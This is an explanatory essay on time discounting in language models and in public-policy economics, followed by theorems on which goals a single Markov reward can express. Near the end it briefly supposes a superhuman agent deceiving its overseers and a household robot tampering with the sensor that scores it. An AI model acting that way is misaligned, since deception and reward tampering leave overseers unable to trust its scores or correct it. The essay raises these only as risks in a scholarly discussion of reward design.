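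Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, did not assume any particular discount curve. They varied the delay and the premium, which is the percentage by which the later sum exceeds the sooner one, and fitted the probability of waiting as

P(later) = σ(b₀ + b₁ × delay + b₂ × premium)

where σ converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If a model discounts in the normal way, a longer delay lowers this probability and a higher premium raises it, so the premium needed to make waiting as attractive as not waiting grows with the delay. Most of the models didn't show this pattern. For Qwen3-4B with reasoning switched on, a longer delay required a smaller premium. Qwen3-8B was the clearest exception and behaved roughly as expected with or without reasoning, although it discounted only weakly over short delays.

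Differences between models can explain only part of the disagreement. GPT-4o is much more capable than the small models in the other studies, but the two 2026 studies disagree even though both include Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B.

Some of the disagreement comes from the fitting methods. The questionnaire's scoring method always returns a positive k, even for a model whose choices don't depend on delay. For example, a model that waited whenever the later sum was at least 50 per cent larger would still receive a k, and the only sign of the problem would be the share of its answers that were consistent with that k. Tak and colleagues used a fit that can reveal a missing or reversed effect of delay. *Utility Engineering* also excluded models with inconsistent curves from its main analysis. Its result therefore describes the shape of the curve only in models that have a consistent one, and is compatible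 with finding that many models don't have one.

The search for switches also fits this explanation. Qwen3-4B switched on 26 of the 27 questions, so it responded to the size of the later sum. But the sums at which it switched implied very different values of k, as expected from a model that responds to amounts but handles delay badly.

The wording of the prompt also matters. The two Qwen models played a 35-year-old adult in one study, while Tak and colleagues gave them no such role and told them to weigh the payoff against the wait. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues, 2025) compared a model's choices under prompts that encouraged it to focus on the future with its choices under prompts that encouraged it to focus on the present, and called the difference the manipulability of its time orientation. The reasoning models DeepSeek-Reasoner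 and grok-3-mini chose later options when the prompt was future-oriented, but adapted only partly to different identities and places. Models that handled these instructions correctly also tended to be future-oriented when deciding as an AI.

A designer who wants an assistant to respect a client's time preferences may welcome some of this flexibility. But it also makes a k measured under one prompt a poor predictor of how the model will choose under another. Since each study used its own questions, nobody can yet say how much of the disagreement comes from the models, the prompts or the fitting. Running all the tests on the same models would help.

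### What a stated choice can tell us

A person who waits 30 days for money can't spend it in the meantime and may worry that it will never arrive. A language model receives no money and doesn't wait, so k can't measure how unpleasant it finds the delay. Its answer may still matter a great deal, because people may act on its advice. In the questionnaire study, the result is even harder to interpret because the model was told to play a 35-year-old adult, and the fitted k may describe how it expects such a person to answer.

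GPT-4o's hyperbolic curve could also come from imitating the many human choices and discussions in its training text. Economists and psychologists have written about discounting for decades, and the 27 questions have been in print since 1999. Imitating financial advice could produce patient answers too, since turning $20,000 into $100,000 over nine and a half years is a return of about 18 per cent a year. The 4B model's mention of inflation over a single week looks like a phrase from financial advice applied where it makes no sense.

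The answers still matter if these explanations are right, because a model that gives impatient advice after imitating impatient people is still giving impatient advice. But the explanations make it risky to extend the findings to situations unlike the questionnaire, such as an agent working on a task for days. The questionnaire offers two labelled sums, whereas an agent deciding whether to test its code now or move on may have to work out for itself that the later benefit exists.

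The 2026 evidence on agents that Rios-Sialer and colleagues cite is more about ability than preference. They cite Neil Sehgal and colleagues, who found that language models failed to keep track of time in negotiations with real-time deadlines, though they could reason successfully when the limit was a number of turns. They also cite Zehong Wang and colleagues, who studied how reasoning agents fail at long-horizon planning. An agent that neglects distant benefits for either reason would look impatient, even if it gave them full weight whenever it noticed them.

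An experiment could separate the two by giving an agent a task like the household robot's, where cleaning brings a benefit now and repairs bring one later. The researchers would first check that the agent can correctly predict what happens if it skips the repairs. If it still skipped them, and did so less often as the later benefit grew or came sooner, that would be much better evidence of discounting than an answer about hypothetical money. Rios-Sialer and colleagues list autonomous agents and tasks with many turns among the open directions for their work, and note that a model's internal representation of time may shift from one turn to the next.

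## Should later outcomes count for less at all?

A fitted k describes how a person or a language model weighs sooner outcomes against later ones, and a designer can set γ to almost any value, but neither fact settles whether later outcomes should count for less. Economists and philosophers have debated that question mainly about public projects, where the people who pay and the people who benefit may be born a century apart.

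Suppose repairing a house today would spare whoever lives there in 100 years a loss of 100, after inflation. The repair may be worth less than 100 now for several reasons. The future residents may be richer, so the loss would hurt them less. The house may burn down before then. The householder could also invest the money instead, and about 14 invested at 2 per cent a year grows to 100 in a century. These reasons all depend on facts that tend to go with delay, whereas pure time preference means giving a benefit less weight only because it comes later.

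### The Ramsey equation

The standard formula for discounting public projects takes its name from Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge mathematician and philosopher who asked in 1928 how much a nation should save:

r = δ + ηg

Here r is the yearly rate for discounting benefits measured in money, δ is the rate of pure time preference, g is the growth rate of consumption per person, and η is how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer. An extra pound does half as much good for someone twice as rich if η = 1, and a quarter as much if η = 2.

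After t years of growth, people are e^(gt) times as rich, so an extra pound does e^(−ηgt) times as much good. Pure time preference multiplies this by e^(−δt), which gives a weight of e^(−(δ+ηg)t).

The best-known dispute over these values followed the review of climate economics that Nicholas Stern wrote for the British government in 2006. The economist William Nordhaus objected that Stern's discount rate was far too low. With values close to those of the two men, a benefit of 100 a century away comes out as follows:

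| | Stern-like values | Nordhaus-like values |
|---|---|---|
| Pure time preference, δ | 0.1% | 1.5% |
| η | 1 | 2 |
| Growth, g | 1.3% | 2% |
| Discount rate, r | 1.4% | 5.5% |
| Wealth in a century, compared with now | 3.7 times | 7.4 times |
| Value of 100 after allowing for wealth | 27 | 1.8 |
| Value after pure time preference as well | 25 | 0.4 |

Most of the gap comes from the assumptions about wealth. If we replace 1.5 per cent with 0.1 per cent in the Nordhaus column, the benefit is still worth only 1.7. (The 5.5 per cent is at the high end for Nordhaus. Drupp, Freeman and colleagues (2018), in *Discounting disentangled*, give his long-term rate as 4.5 per cent, which would make the benefit worth 1.1.)

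The wealth effect can also make later benefits count for more. If consumption shrank by 1 per cent a year, the Stern-like values of δ and η would give a discount rate of −0.9 per cent, and a benefit of 100 received in a century would be worth about 246 today.

The equation has no separate term for the chance that the future doesn't arrive, so economists often include that chance in δ. Stern's 0.1 per cent stood for the yearly risk of human extinction. It therefore accounts for the chance of survival, as γ = 0.99 can account for a 1 per cent chance of being switched off, and involves no pure time preference.

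Returns on investment are relevant because, in Ramsey's model of optimal saving, r also equals the return on capital. *Choosing the Future* (Millner and Heal, 2021) distinguishes two main approaches to choosing a rate, one based on market prices and the other on ethics. The market approach, which uses these returns, can lead to very high rates. *Musings On The Social Discount Rate* (Harberger and Jenkins, 2026) estimates an average of around 8 per cent for advanced countries. At that rate, 100 a century from now is worth about 0.03 today. But a high return only shows that there may be a cheaper way to help the future residents. If the householder skips the repair and spends the money on a holiday, the residents suffer the loss without compensation.

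The distinction affects what belongs in an agent's γ. If the agent's rewards measure how much good an outcome does, they already reflect the wealth of the people affected, and a γ based on the full rate r would count that wealth twice. Freeman and Groom (2026) point out in *Green Book Discount Rate Review* that instead of adjusting a discount rate, one could always adjust the estimated benefits and get the same present value.

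### The case against pure time preference

Ramsey called discounting later enjoyments ethically indefensible and blamed the practice on a weak imagination. Tyler Cowen and Derek Parfit argued in 1992 that distance in time is no better a reason for caring less about someone than distance in space. If delay tends to bring uncertainty or greater wealth, we can account for those directly, which leaves no reason to discount for the date itself.

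Small rates also have extreme consequences over long periods. At δ = 1.5 per cent, one life today counts for as much as 4.5 lives a century from now, about 1,800 in 500 years and over 3 million in 1,000 years.

One defence of a positive rate appeals to special obligations. Most people think parents may favour their own children over strangers, and we might have similar ties to the generations closest to us. One philosopher surveyed in *Philosophers and economists agree on climate policy paths but for different reasons* (Nesje, Drupp and colleagues, 2023) thought it acceptable, and often required, to give more weight to people "nearer and dearer to us". Mogensen suggests in *The only ethical argument for positive delta* that moral philosophers broadly agree on a rate of zero because they may have neglected such reasons.

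Parfit objected that such ties give us no reason to discount grave harms. A parent may buy presents only for their own child, but may not poison the neighbour's child to save money. His objection applies to climate change and to any project with dangerous side effects. The argument from ties also gives little support for a constant discount rate. Someone born in 1,000 years and someone born in 2,000 years are both strangers to us, so it is hard to see why the second should count for millions of times less than the first.

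Another defence of discounting is that equal treatment would require too much of people alive today. Future generations are so numerous that almost any lasting benefit to them could justify a heavy sacrifice now. In a simple model where all income comes from capital with a return of 4 per cent, the best plan saves a share of income equal to (4 − δ)/(4η), with δ in per cent. The Stern-like values give 97.5 per cent, which is absurd. Raising δ to 1.5 per cent lowers the share to 62.5 per cent, but leaving δ at 0.1 per cent and raising η to 2 lowers it to 49 per cent. Much of the original plan's apparent unfairness is that poorer people give up nearly all their income for richer ones, and raising η addresses that directly. If the plan still requires too much, we can limit how much any generation has to sacrifice. A positive δ is a poor substitute for such a limit, because it also reduces the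 weight of harms that we could prevent with almost no sacrifice.

A third group of economists start from people's actual preferences. People do discount their own future, and one economist in the 2018 survey favoured "some deference to individuals' own preference parameters". This is reasonable when a decision affects only the people whose preferences we consult, but much less convincing when others bear the consequences, since people who aren't born yet can't vote, lend or borrow. Even for a single person, the questionnaires in the previous section give rates far too steep for public policy.

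### What surveyed experts hold

Drupp and colleagues wrote to 627 economists who had published on discounting in leading journals, and 185 gave numerical answers. The most common value for pure time preference was zero, and 38 per cent of respondents chose 0.1 per cent or less. But the median was 0.5 per cent, the mean was 1.1 per cent and the highest answer was 8 per cent. Drupp and colleagues conclude that they can't confirm the "broad consensus" for a rate at or near zero that the UN's climate panel reported in 2014.

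The economists agreed more about the overall discount rate. Their median recommendation was 2 per cent, and more than three-quarters found that figure acceptable. Most of them weren't simply applying the Ramsey equation, however. When Drupp and colleagues put each economist's own δ, η and g into it, the average came to 3.48 per cent, while the average rate they recommended was 2.27 per cent. Uncertainty about growth explains some of the difference, because it gives a cautious planner a reason to save more. If growth varies randomly from year to year with standard deviation σ, the equation becomes

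r = δ + ηg − ½η(η + 1)σ²

With η = 2 and σ = 4 per cent, the last term lowers the rate by about half a percentage point. Other economists mentioned goods such as unspoilt nature, which may become more valuable as they become scarcer.

Nesje and colleagues later asked philosophers who had written on discounting the same questions. Their median for pure time preference was 0.075 per cent, well below the economists' 0.5 per cent, but their median for η was higher, at 1.25 instead of 1. The two differences nearly cancelled out in a standard climate model, where the philosophers' medians implied that emitting a ton of carbon dioxide in 2020 did $219 of damage and the economists' implied $227. Only 14 philosophers answered the question about pure time preference, so the exact median means little. About half of those who replied gave no numbers, and many were uncomfortable reducing the problem to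 a few parameters.

The British government is now reconsidering its own rate. Its guidance has used 3.5 per cent, made up of 0.5 for pure time preference, 2 for growing wealth and 1 for catastrophic risk. In February 2026, CETEx, a research centre at the London School of Economics, called for pure time preference to be zero. In June, Freeman and Groom recommended keeping it at 0.5 per cent in an independent report for the Treasury, although they also consider zero plausible and note that good evidence on social preferences is scarce. Their new Ramsey estimate is

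0.5 + 1.25 × 1.5 − 0.5 = 1.875 per cent

where the last 0.5 allows for rare economic disasters. They round this to 2 after comparing it with market yields and other evidence, then add 1 for the risk of a typical project. The resulting 3 per cent falls to 2.5 per cent after 30 years and 2.25 per cent after 75, so a benefit of 100 a century away would be worth about 8.

Freeman and Groom also want the benefits of projects that affect future generations to be reported year by year without discounting, so that officials can discuss fairness separately. This seems a sensible response to the disagreement, because someone who rejects pure time preference can then see what the discounted total leaves out.

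### Why an endless future makes equal treatment difficult

The ethical arguments make pure time preference look weak, but there is also a mathematical argument for it when the future has no end. Such a future can be represented as an endless stream of numbers, each giving the well-being of one generation. We would like to rank these streams without favouring any generation.

In 1960 Tjalling Koopmans showed that some plausible axioms already rule this out. He assumed that a continuous numerical function represents the ranking, that the first generation's outcome matters, and that there is a best and a worst stream. He also assumed that if two streams begin with the same outcome, we can delete it and move everything else forward one step without changing their ranking. With some further assumptions about independence between periods, the value of a stream takes the form

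value = well-being now + γ × value of the rest

A stream of well-being that stays at 1 forever has a finite value only if γ is below 1. Koopmans therefore derived impatience without assuming it. He also found that some impatience remains even under weaker assumptions about independence.

Peter Diamond's 1965 result makes the conflict clearer. It uses three conditions:

- Equal treatment: if two generations swap their levels of well-being, the stream is exactly as good as before.
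- The strong Pareto principle: a stream is better if at least one generation is better off and none is worse off.
- Continuity: if a series of streams gets closer and closer to some final stream, and all of them are at least as good as a given alternative, then the final stream is too. (The axiom about gambles that is also called continuity is a different one.)

No complete ranking satisfies all three. The simplest version of the argument uses streams in which one generation has a well-being of 1 and all the others have 0. By equal treatment, all these streams are equally good. As the 1 moves to the second generation, then the third, and so on, the stream matches the all-zero stream for longer and longer, so by continuity the all-zero stream must be as good as the one we started with. But by the Pareto principle, the all-zero stream is worse. A discounted sum avoids the contradiction by violating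 equal treatment, since the value of the 1 shrinks towards zero as it moves later.

Diamond's theorem also holds for a weaker form of continuity, in which two streams are close only if no generation's well-being differs much between them. The result therefore doesn't depend on treating a good life as smaller because it is far in the future.

Kaushik Basu and Tapan Mitra showed in 2003 that, even without requiring continuity, no function that gives each stream a real number can satisfy both equal treatment and the strong Pareto principle. This holds even if well-being can only be 0 or 1.

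To see why, label each generation with a different fraction between 0 and 1, using every such fraction. This is possible because the fractions can be arranged in an endless list. For any cut-off p between 0 and 1, let S(p) be the stream in which generations with labels below p have a well-being of 1 and the rest have 0. Let S⁺(p) be the same stream with one more generation raised from 0 to 1. By the Pareto principle, S⁺(p) has a higher score than S(p), so there is a gap between the two scores.

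For any higher cut-off q, infinitely many generations have labels between p and q. Equal treatment lets us move the extra 1 in S⁺(p) to one of these generations without changing the score. S(q) gives a 1 to every generation that has one in this rearranged stream, and to others as well, so S(q) has a higher score. The gap for p therefore lies entirely below the gap for q, so gaps for different cut-offs never overlap.

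Each gap contains at least one fraction, and no two gaps share one. But the cut-offs include all the real numbers between 0 and 1, and Cantor proved that there are too many of these to give each its own fraction, so the scores can't exist.

### What the theorems force, and what it costs to avoid them

Basu and Mitra's theorem shows that a numerical score satisfying the Pareto principle must treat some generations unequally, but not which ones. If the score is a weighted sum, the distant future must count for less. The weights must be positive to satisfy the Pareto principle, and they must add up to a finite total for a stream of 1s to have a finite value. They therefore eventually shrink towards zero, even if they rise at first.

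The theorems allow the weight of later rewards to fall arbitrarily slowly. At γ = 0.999999, a reward's weight takes about 693,000 steps to halve. Defending a pure time preference of 1.5 per cent, or even 0.5 per cent, therefore requires a separate argument. Moving γ closer to 1 doesn't make earlier and later rewards count equally, since even a Blackwell-optimal policy takes the earlier of two otherwise identical rewards.

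A finite horizon avoids the problem, because we can add up the well-being of a fixed number of generations with equal weights. But everyone after the cut-off counts for nothing, which is worse than discounting unless the future ends there. An uncertain end, such as Stern's yearly risk of extinction, is easier to defend, because every generation that exists counts equally. The expected undiscounted total can still become infinite, though, if there is even a small chance that the future never ends.

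Average reward treats generations equally and gives a single number, so it must violate the strong Pareto principle. It does so by ignoring one-off gains.

We could also give up on ranking every pair of streams. Ramsey didn't discount, and he kept his sums finite by measuring how far each generation fell short of the best attainable state, which he called Bliss. This works only if the total shortfall is finite. Later economists proposed the overtaking criterion, which compares running totals and prefers one stream if its total is ahead from some point on. It satisfies the Pareto principle and treats any two generations equally, but it leaves some streams unranked. For example:

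1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, …

0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, …

The first stream leads after one generation, the second after three, and the first again after five, and the lead keeps changing forever. An agent facing this choice would need another rule to decide.

Lars-Gunnar Svensson proved in 1980 that there exist complete rankings that satisfy both equal treatment and the strong Pareto principle, although no numerical score can represent them. William Zame and Luc Lauwers later showed that no one can describe such a ranking explicitly, so a designer couldn't program an agent to follow one.

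## Which goals can a single reward express?

There are rankings of endless futures that no numerical score can represent. Reinforcement learning also requires the score to break down into rewards that the agent receives one step at a time. So a designer may be able to rank everything an agent might do and still find that no reward function produces that ranking.

Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis (2004) is that we can treat any goal as maximizing the expected sum of a single reward signal. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) works out the conditions under which this is true.

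### Four axioms and a utility function

Bowling and colleagues treat a goal as a preference between histories, where a history is the full sequence of an agent's observations and actions. Chance affects what happens, so the preference must also cover gambles between histories. They start from four axioms about such preferences that von Neumann and Morgenstern used:

- Completeness: of any two options, one is better or they are equally good. A householder choosing between a robot that keeps the house spotless and one that keeps their father company must prefer one or be indifferent. They can't say that the two don't compare. (Philosophers dispute whether reason demands this.)
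- Transitivity: if a clean kitchen is better than a clean hall, and a clean hall is better than clean windows, then a clean kitchen is better than clean windows.
- Independence: mixing two options with the same third option, at the same odds, doesn't change which is better. If the householder prefers a clean kitchen to a clean hall, they must also prefer a 50 per cent chance of a clean kitchen to a 50 per cent chance of a clean hall, when the robot's battery is otherwise flat in both cases.
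- Continuity: an option ranked between a better and a worse one is as good as some gamble between those two. Suppose the householder ranks a spotless house above an ordinary one, and an ordinary one above a burnt-down one. At some risk of fire, perhaps a tiny one, they must be indifferent between the ordinary house and a gamble between the other two.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that a preference satisfies all four axioms if and only if we can give each outcome a number, its utility, so that the preferred gamble of any two is always the one with the higher expected utility. We can choose the zero and the unit of the scale freely, and the preference then determines every other utility. Suppose we give the spotless house a utility of 1 and the burnt-down house 0. If the householder is indifferent between the ordinary house and a gamble that yields the spotless house but carries a 1 in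 1,000 risk of burning it down, then the ordinary house has a utility of 0.999.

### Why the whole history is too much

These four axioms already guarantee a reward of a kind. After each step, we can pay the agent the change in the utility of its history:

reward = utility of the history with the latest step − utility of the history before it

If the utility starts at 0 and then goes to 2, 1 and 5, the rewards are 2, −1 and 4, which add up to 5. The intermediate utilities always cancel, so the rewards add up to the utility of the whole history. Bowling and colleagues conclude that the reward hypothesis is trivially true if the reward may depend on everything that has happened so far.

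A reward that depends on the whole history is of little use for training. With two states and two actions, there are about 10³⁰ possible histories of 50 steps, so an agent would almost never see the same one twice. It may not even have enough memory to compute its reward. Reinforcement learning normally uses a Markov reward, which depends only on the latest state and action, but the four axioms don't guarantee that one exists.

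### The fifth axiom

Bowling and colleagues add an axiom that they call temporal γ-indifference. Suppose the same step t could come before either of two futures, A and B. The axiom requires that

u(t, then A) − u(t, then B) = γ(t) × [u(A) − u(B)]

where u is the utility and γ(t) is a number from 0 to 1. Putting a step in front of two futures may therefore shrink the difference between them, but it can't enlarge or reverse it.

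We can also state the axiom in terms of gambles instead of utilities. When γ(t) = 1, an even chance of "t, then A" or B must be as good as an even chance of "t, then B" or A. Both gambles give the same chances of t, A and B, and differ only in which future t delays. For a smaller γ(t), the two gambles use unequal odds. At γ(t) = 0.9, for example, the delayed future has a probability of 0.526 instead of 0.5.

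A Markov reward follows quickly. Let B be the empty history, in which nothing further happens, and give it a utility of 0. The equation then becomes

u(t, then A) = r(t) + γ(t) × u(A)

where r(t) is the utility of the step on its own. This is the usual formula for a discounted return, and r(t) depends only on the latest step. Bowling and colleagues prove that a preference has a Markov reward of this form if and only if it satisfies all five axioms.

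The discount γ(t) can differ between steps. It can be 1 during a task and 0 at the step that ends it, which gives an undiscounted sum for each episode. A constant γ below 1 gives the ordinary discounted return. Engineers usually choose γ to make learning work, but in this theorem a fully specified preference determines it.

The theorem also covers a designer who trains an agent to pursue the designer's goals. The reward then depends on what the designer observes, which may include things the agent can't see. To extend the ranking to agents that never stop, Bowling and colleagues assume that one policy is at least as good as another if, from some point on, its histories are at least as good. This assumption resembles the overtaking criterion for endless futures.

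### A rational preference that no fixed discount fits

A designer who insists on one γ for every step rules out some preferences that look perfectly reasonable. Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, imagines an agent that walks for ever along the side of a cliff on a low, a middle or a high path. It can step down one path at a time but can't climb back up. He assigns these utilities:

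| Plan | Utility |
|---|---|
| Stay on the low path | 100 |
| Stay on the middle path | 0 |
| Stay on the high path | 50 |
| From the middle path, step down at once | 80 |
| From the middle path, walk one step, then step down | 70 |
| From the high path, go straight down to the low path | 70 |
| From the high path, walk one step, then go straight down | 60 |

Adding a step along the middle path before a plan worth 80 gives a plan worth 70, so the reward for that step must be 70 − 80γ. Similarly, the reward for a step along the high path must be 60 − 70γ. The middle path's reward is higher by 10(1 − γ), so staying on it forever is worth 10 more than staying on the high path, whatever γ is. At γ = 0.9, the two values are −20 and −30. But the table gives the middle path a utility of 0 and the high path a utility of 50, so these rewards rank the two paths in the wrong order.

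Letting the discount vary between paths solves the problem. Every number in the table fits if the middle path has a reward of 0 and a discount of 0.875, and the high path has a reward of 25 and a discount of 0.5.

Pitis derives discounts of this kind from seven axioms. Four are a version of von Neumann and Morgenstern's. The others require the agent to be indifferent between policies that lead to identical behaviour, to rank plans the same way before and after it takes its next action, and to care less and less about what happens after step n as n grows. These axioms allow a discount above 1 at some steps. Suppose an agent's discount is 1.2 on the high path, where it has an even chance of slipping to the middle path at each step. The plan of staying on the high path as long as possible, then stepping down after a slip, has a finite utility of 182.5 because the agent is very unlikely to stay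 on the high path for long.

A fixed γ is less of a problem if we care only about the best policy. Pitis proves that for any γ below 1 there is a reward function that gives the best policy its correct value. On the cliff, the rewards for γ = 0.9 correctly rank going straight down first, but they misrank suboptimal policies, such as staying on the middle path and staying on the high one. An agent that hasn't yet learned to go all the way down could therefore get worse while its measured return improves.

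### Different cloths in different rooms

Some goals can't be expressed by any Markov reward, even if the designer can choose the discount. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with two states and two actions, which we can turn into a household task. A robot alternates between the kitchen and the bathroom regardless of its actions, and uses either a red or a blue cloth in each. For hygiene, the householder wants it to use different cloths in the two rooms, but doesn't mind which cloth goes where.

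Suppose the designer gives a reward of 1 for using red in the kitchen and 1 for using blue in the bathroom. If γ = 0.9 and the robot starts in the kitchen, its four policies have these returns:

| Kitchen | Bathroom | Acceptable | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | Blue | Yes | 10.00 |
| Blue | Red | Yes | 0 |
| Red | Red | No | 5.26 |
| Blue | Blue | No | 4.74 |

The returns of the two acceptable policies add up to 10, and so do those of the two unacceptable ones. This happens with any Markov reward. Let K stand for the discounted total from all the steps in the kitchen with a given cloth, and B for the total from the bathroom. Then

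acceptable: (K_red + B_blue) + (K_blue + B_red)

unacceptable: (K_red + B_red) + (K_blue + B_blue)

Both lines contain the same four terms. If each acceptable policy had a higher return than each unacceptable one, the first line would have to be larger than the second, which is impossible.

Abel and colleagues state that no reward would work even if the robot's actions affected which room it went to next. An agent can get from any policy to a best one by changing its action in one state at a time, without ever lowering the policy's value. Changing one cloth in an acceptable policy makes it unacceptable. The route from the worse acceptable policy to the better one therefore passes through an unacceptable policy whose value is at least as high as that of the starting policy.

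Rewarding a single acceptable policy is much easier. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that for any policy that always takes the same action in the same state, some Markov reward makes that policy optimal. The reward in the table makes it optimal to use red in the kitchen and blue in the bathroom. But Skalse and Abate point out that agents often fail to find the best policy in a complex environment, so the ranking of the other policies matters too. In the table, a robot that uses red everywhere scores 5.26, while one that uses blue in the kitchen and red in the bathroom scores 0, even though it does exactly what the householder wants.

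The cloth problem violates the fifth axiom because changing the cloth used in the kitchen reverses which cloth is better in the bathroom. Blue is better after red, and red is better after blue. The designer can fix this by adding the last cloth used to the robot's state and rewarding the robot for switching cloths between rooms. Both acceptable policies then earn that reward at every step after the first. In principle, a designer can repair any goal of this kind by adding enough of the past to the state, but each addition gives the agent more states to learn about.

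Abel and colleagues also designed an algorithm that finds a suitable Markov reward or reports that none exists. It needs a complete description of the environment and of the acceptable policies. They tested it on 200 random sets of acceptable policies at a time, usually in environments with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some sets had no suitable reward, and the share that had one fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. Random sets may not resemble people's actual goals, but the result suggests that the cloth problem isn't a rare case.

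### Caution about risk

Suppose a robot can earn a reward of 5 for certain or take an even chance of 11 or 0. A robot that maximises expected reward takes the gamble, which is worth 5.5 on average. A cautious householder may prefer the certain 5, and the four original axioms allow this. For example, if the householder's utility is the square root of the total reward, the certain option has an expected utility of 2.24 and the gamble 1.66.

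This utility is hard to turn into a reward for each step, because an extra 1 raises the square root by 1 if the total so far is 0, but only by 0.41 if the total so far is 1. A Markov reward can't reflect this difference unless the state records the total. Skalse and Abate prove a more general result for γ of at least 0.5. If two Markov rewards rank every conceivable sequence of states and actions in the same way, then the return of one is a positive multiple of the other's plus a constant. The standard formulas for risk aversion transform the return nonlinearly, so no Markov reward can reproduce them.

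The theorem covers every conceivable sequence, including those that can't occur in a given environment. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that other transformations are possible in some environments, such as those where each state can be reached by only one history. To use one, the designer would have to know the environment in detail, and the reward might not work in any other.

In an example from Bowling and colleagues, an agent first receives a reward of 0 or 1 with equal probability, then chooses a second reward of 0 or 1. Its goal is to maximize its average total reward minus a penalty for variance in that total. If it always chooses 1, its total is 1 or 2, with an average of 1.5 and a variance of 0.25. If it chooses the opposite of its first reward, its total is always 1. The second policy is better when the penalty is more than 2 per unit of variance, but the agent can follow it only if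 it remembers its first reward.

Bowling and colleagues attribute this problem to the fifth axiom and suggest adding the missing information to the state. That would make the right behaviour possible, but the goal also violates independence. With a penalty above 2, it ranks a certain total of 0 above an even chance of 0 or 1, although the gamble never gives a lower total. No reward can rank all gambles this way, however much the agent remembers, and a designer probably should not want one to.

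### Several objectives and open options

Skalse and Abate also studied agents with several rewards and a rule that ranks policies by their expected return on each reward. They prove that if any single Markov reward gives the same ranking in the same environment, then a weighted sum of the original rewards does too. Apart from special cases, a single Markov reward therefore cannot express the goals of maximising the lowest return, maximising one return only after securing a minimum on another, or putting one reward strictly before the rest. They compare the theorem to a 1955 result by the economist John Harsanyi, who showed under similar assumptions that a group's utility must be a weighted sum of its members' utilities.

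A single reward can't express some goals. For example, a robot can follow one policy that earns 10 for cleanliness and 0 for the condition of the house, or another that earns 0 and 10. If it flips a coin at the start to choose between them, its expected returns are 5 and 5. A householder who judges policies by the lower of the two expected returns gives the coin flip a 5 and each policy a 0. But under any single reward, the coin flip's expected return is the average of the two policies' expected returns, so no single reward can rank the coin flip above both.

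This preference violates independence, and a defender of scalar reward could fairly call it confused, because the householder ends up with one of the two results they consider bad however the coin lands. Strict priorities are harder to dismiss. Someone who wouldn't accept any increase in the risk of fire for a cleaner house violates continuity, but many people would consider that priority a sensible instruction to give a robot.

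Several rewards together can also express goals that a single one can't. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that some set of Markov rewards can always characterise a given set of acceptable policies, if each policy takes a fixed action in each state. In the example of the two cloths, one reward could count uses of the red cloth and another could count uses of the blue one. The acceptable policies score well on both rewards, while each unacceptable policy scores 0 on one.

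Another group of goals concerns what an agent could do, whether or not it does it. For example, a householder may want the robot to always be able to get back to its charger. A designer who knows the house completely can list the places from which the robot can't return and attach a penalty to each. But Skalse and Abate prove that, except in trivial cases, no single ordinary reward function expresses such a goal in every environment. The list of penalties for one house could be wrong for another that has a ramp instead of stairs.

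### Is reward enough?

*Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) makes a claim about abilities rather than goals. It proposes that intelligence "can be understood as subserving the maximisation of reward by an agent" in its environment. In one example, an agent receives a reward of 1 for each round pebble it collects. To collect as many as possible, it might have to recognise pebbles, understand the tides, persuade people to help and eventually build a company. Sutton was one of the paper's four authors, but this hypothesis doesn't depend on his earlier one. An agent might become highly intelligent by collecting pebbles even if no Markov reward could teach it to use different cloths in different rooms.

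TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021) called the claim "so vague as to be almost meaningless" and objected that Silver and colleagues offered no specific evidence. The complaint is partly justified, because almost any fixed policy is optimal under some reward, so saying that an intelligent agent maximises some reward tells us little. The claim that a simple reward in a rich environment would produce general intelligence is much more informative, and researchers could test it.

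Silver and colleagues wrote that a single reward can represent weighted combinations of objectives, different trade-offs over time and different attitudes to risk. *Scalar reward is not enough*, the best-known reply, argues that weights can't select every compromise. If three plans score 10 and 0, 4 and 4, and 0 and 10 on two objectives, the middle plan never has the highest weighted sum, because with weights that sum to 1, one of the others always scores at least 5. The theorems support both sides in part. A Markov reward can represent any weighted sum, and many trade-offs over time if the discount may vary. It can represent caution about risk only if the state records enough of the past, and it can't represent strict priorities in general.

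The critics also argue from biology. People and animals pursue food, water, safety and company, and the value of each changes with circumstances. Food, for example, is worth more to a hungry animal. But a single reward can also depend on the state, including how hungry the animal is, which weakens this evidence. The critics accept that evolution selected for reproduction alone and still produced creatures with many separate drives. They also accept that an artificial agent trained on one reward might develop several internal rewards, but they think building them in is more practical.

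Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley's case about learning is stronger. *Scalar reward is not enough for aligned AGI* (2022) describes a task in which an agent must reach a threshold on one objective and then do as well as possible on another. The agent's score on the first objective may rise above the threshold and fall back again, so a designer who uses a single reward has to withhold it until the end of the episode, which gives the agent much less feedback to learn from. An agent with a separate reward for each objective gets feedback at every step. It can also learn policies for many possible trade-offs in advance and switch between them when people change their priorities, whereas an agent with a single reward has to learn again from the new reward.

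However, Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley expect methods with several objectives to need more computation than methods with one, and note that researchers have studied them far less. They also acknowledge that an agent with several objectives still combines its scores into one number when it acts. On this point, the dispute is mainly about when to combine the objectives. If the designer combines them before training, the agent gets no information about the separate objectives that make up its reward.

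Silver and colleagues present the pebble collector as a sign of how much a simple reward could achieve. Their critics compare it to the paperclip maximiser, a thought experiment in which a superintelligent machine uses up the world's resources to make paperclips. The critics want designers to include separate objectives for safety and for legal and ethical limits. People could then see which trade-off led to a bad decision and correct it, and the agent could ask for help when unsure which trade-off they wanted.

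None of this requires a goal that a single reward can't express. A designer could subtract a large penalty for harm from the reward for pebbles. And an agent with ten objectives is still dangerous if its designers forget the one that matters. Separate scores help because people can inspect and adjust them, but only while the scores are accurate and the agent is honest. The critics concede that a superhuman agent might deceive its overseers however many objectives it has. Even a household robot scored separately on cleanliness and the condition of the house would gain from tampering with the sensor that measures the condition.

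## What happens when one agent serves objectives with different discount rates?

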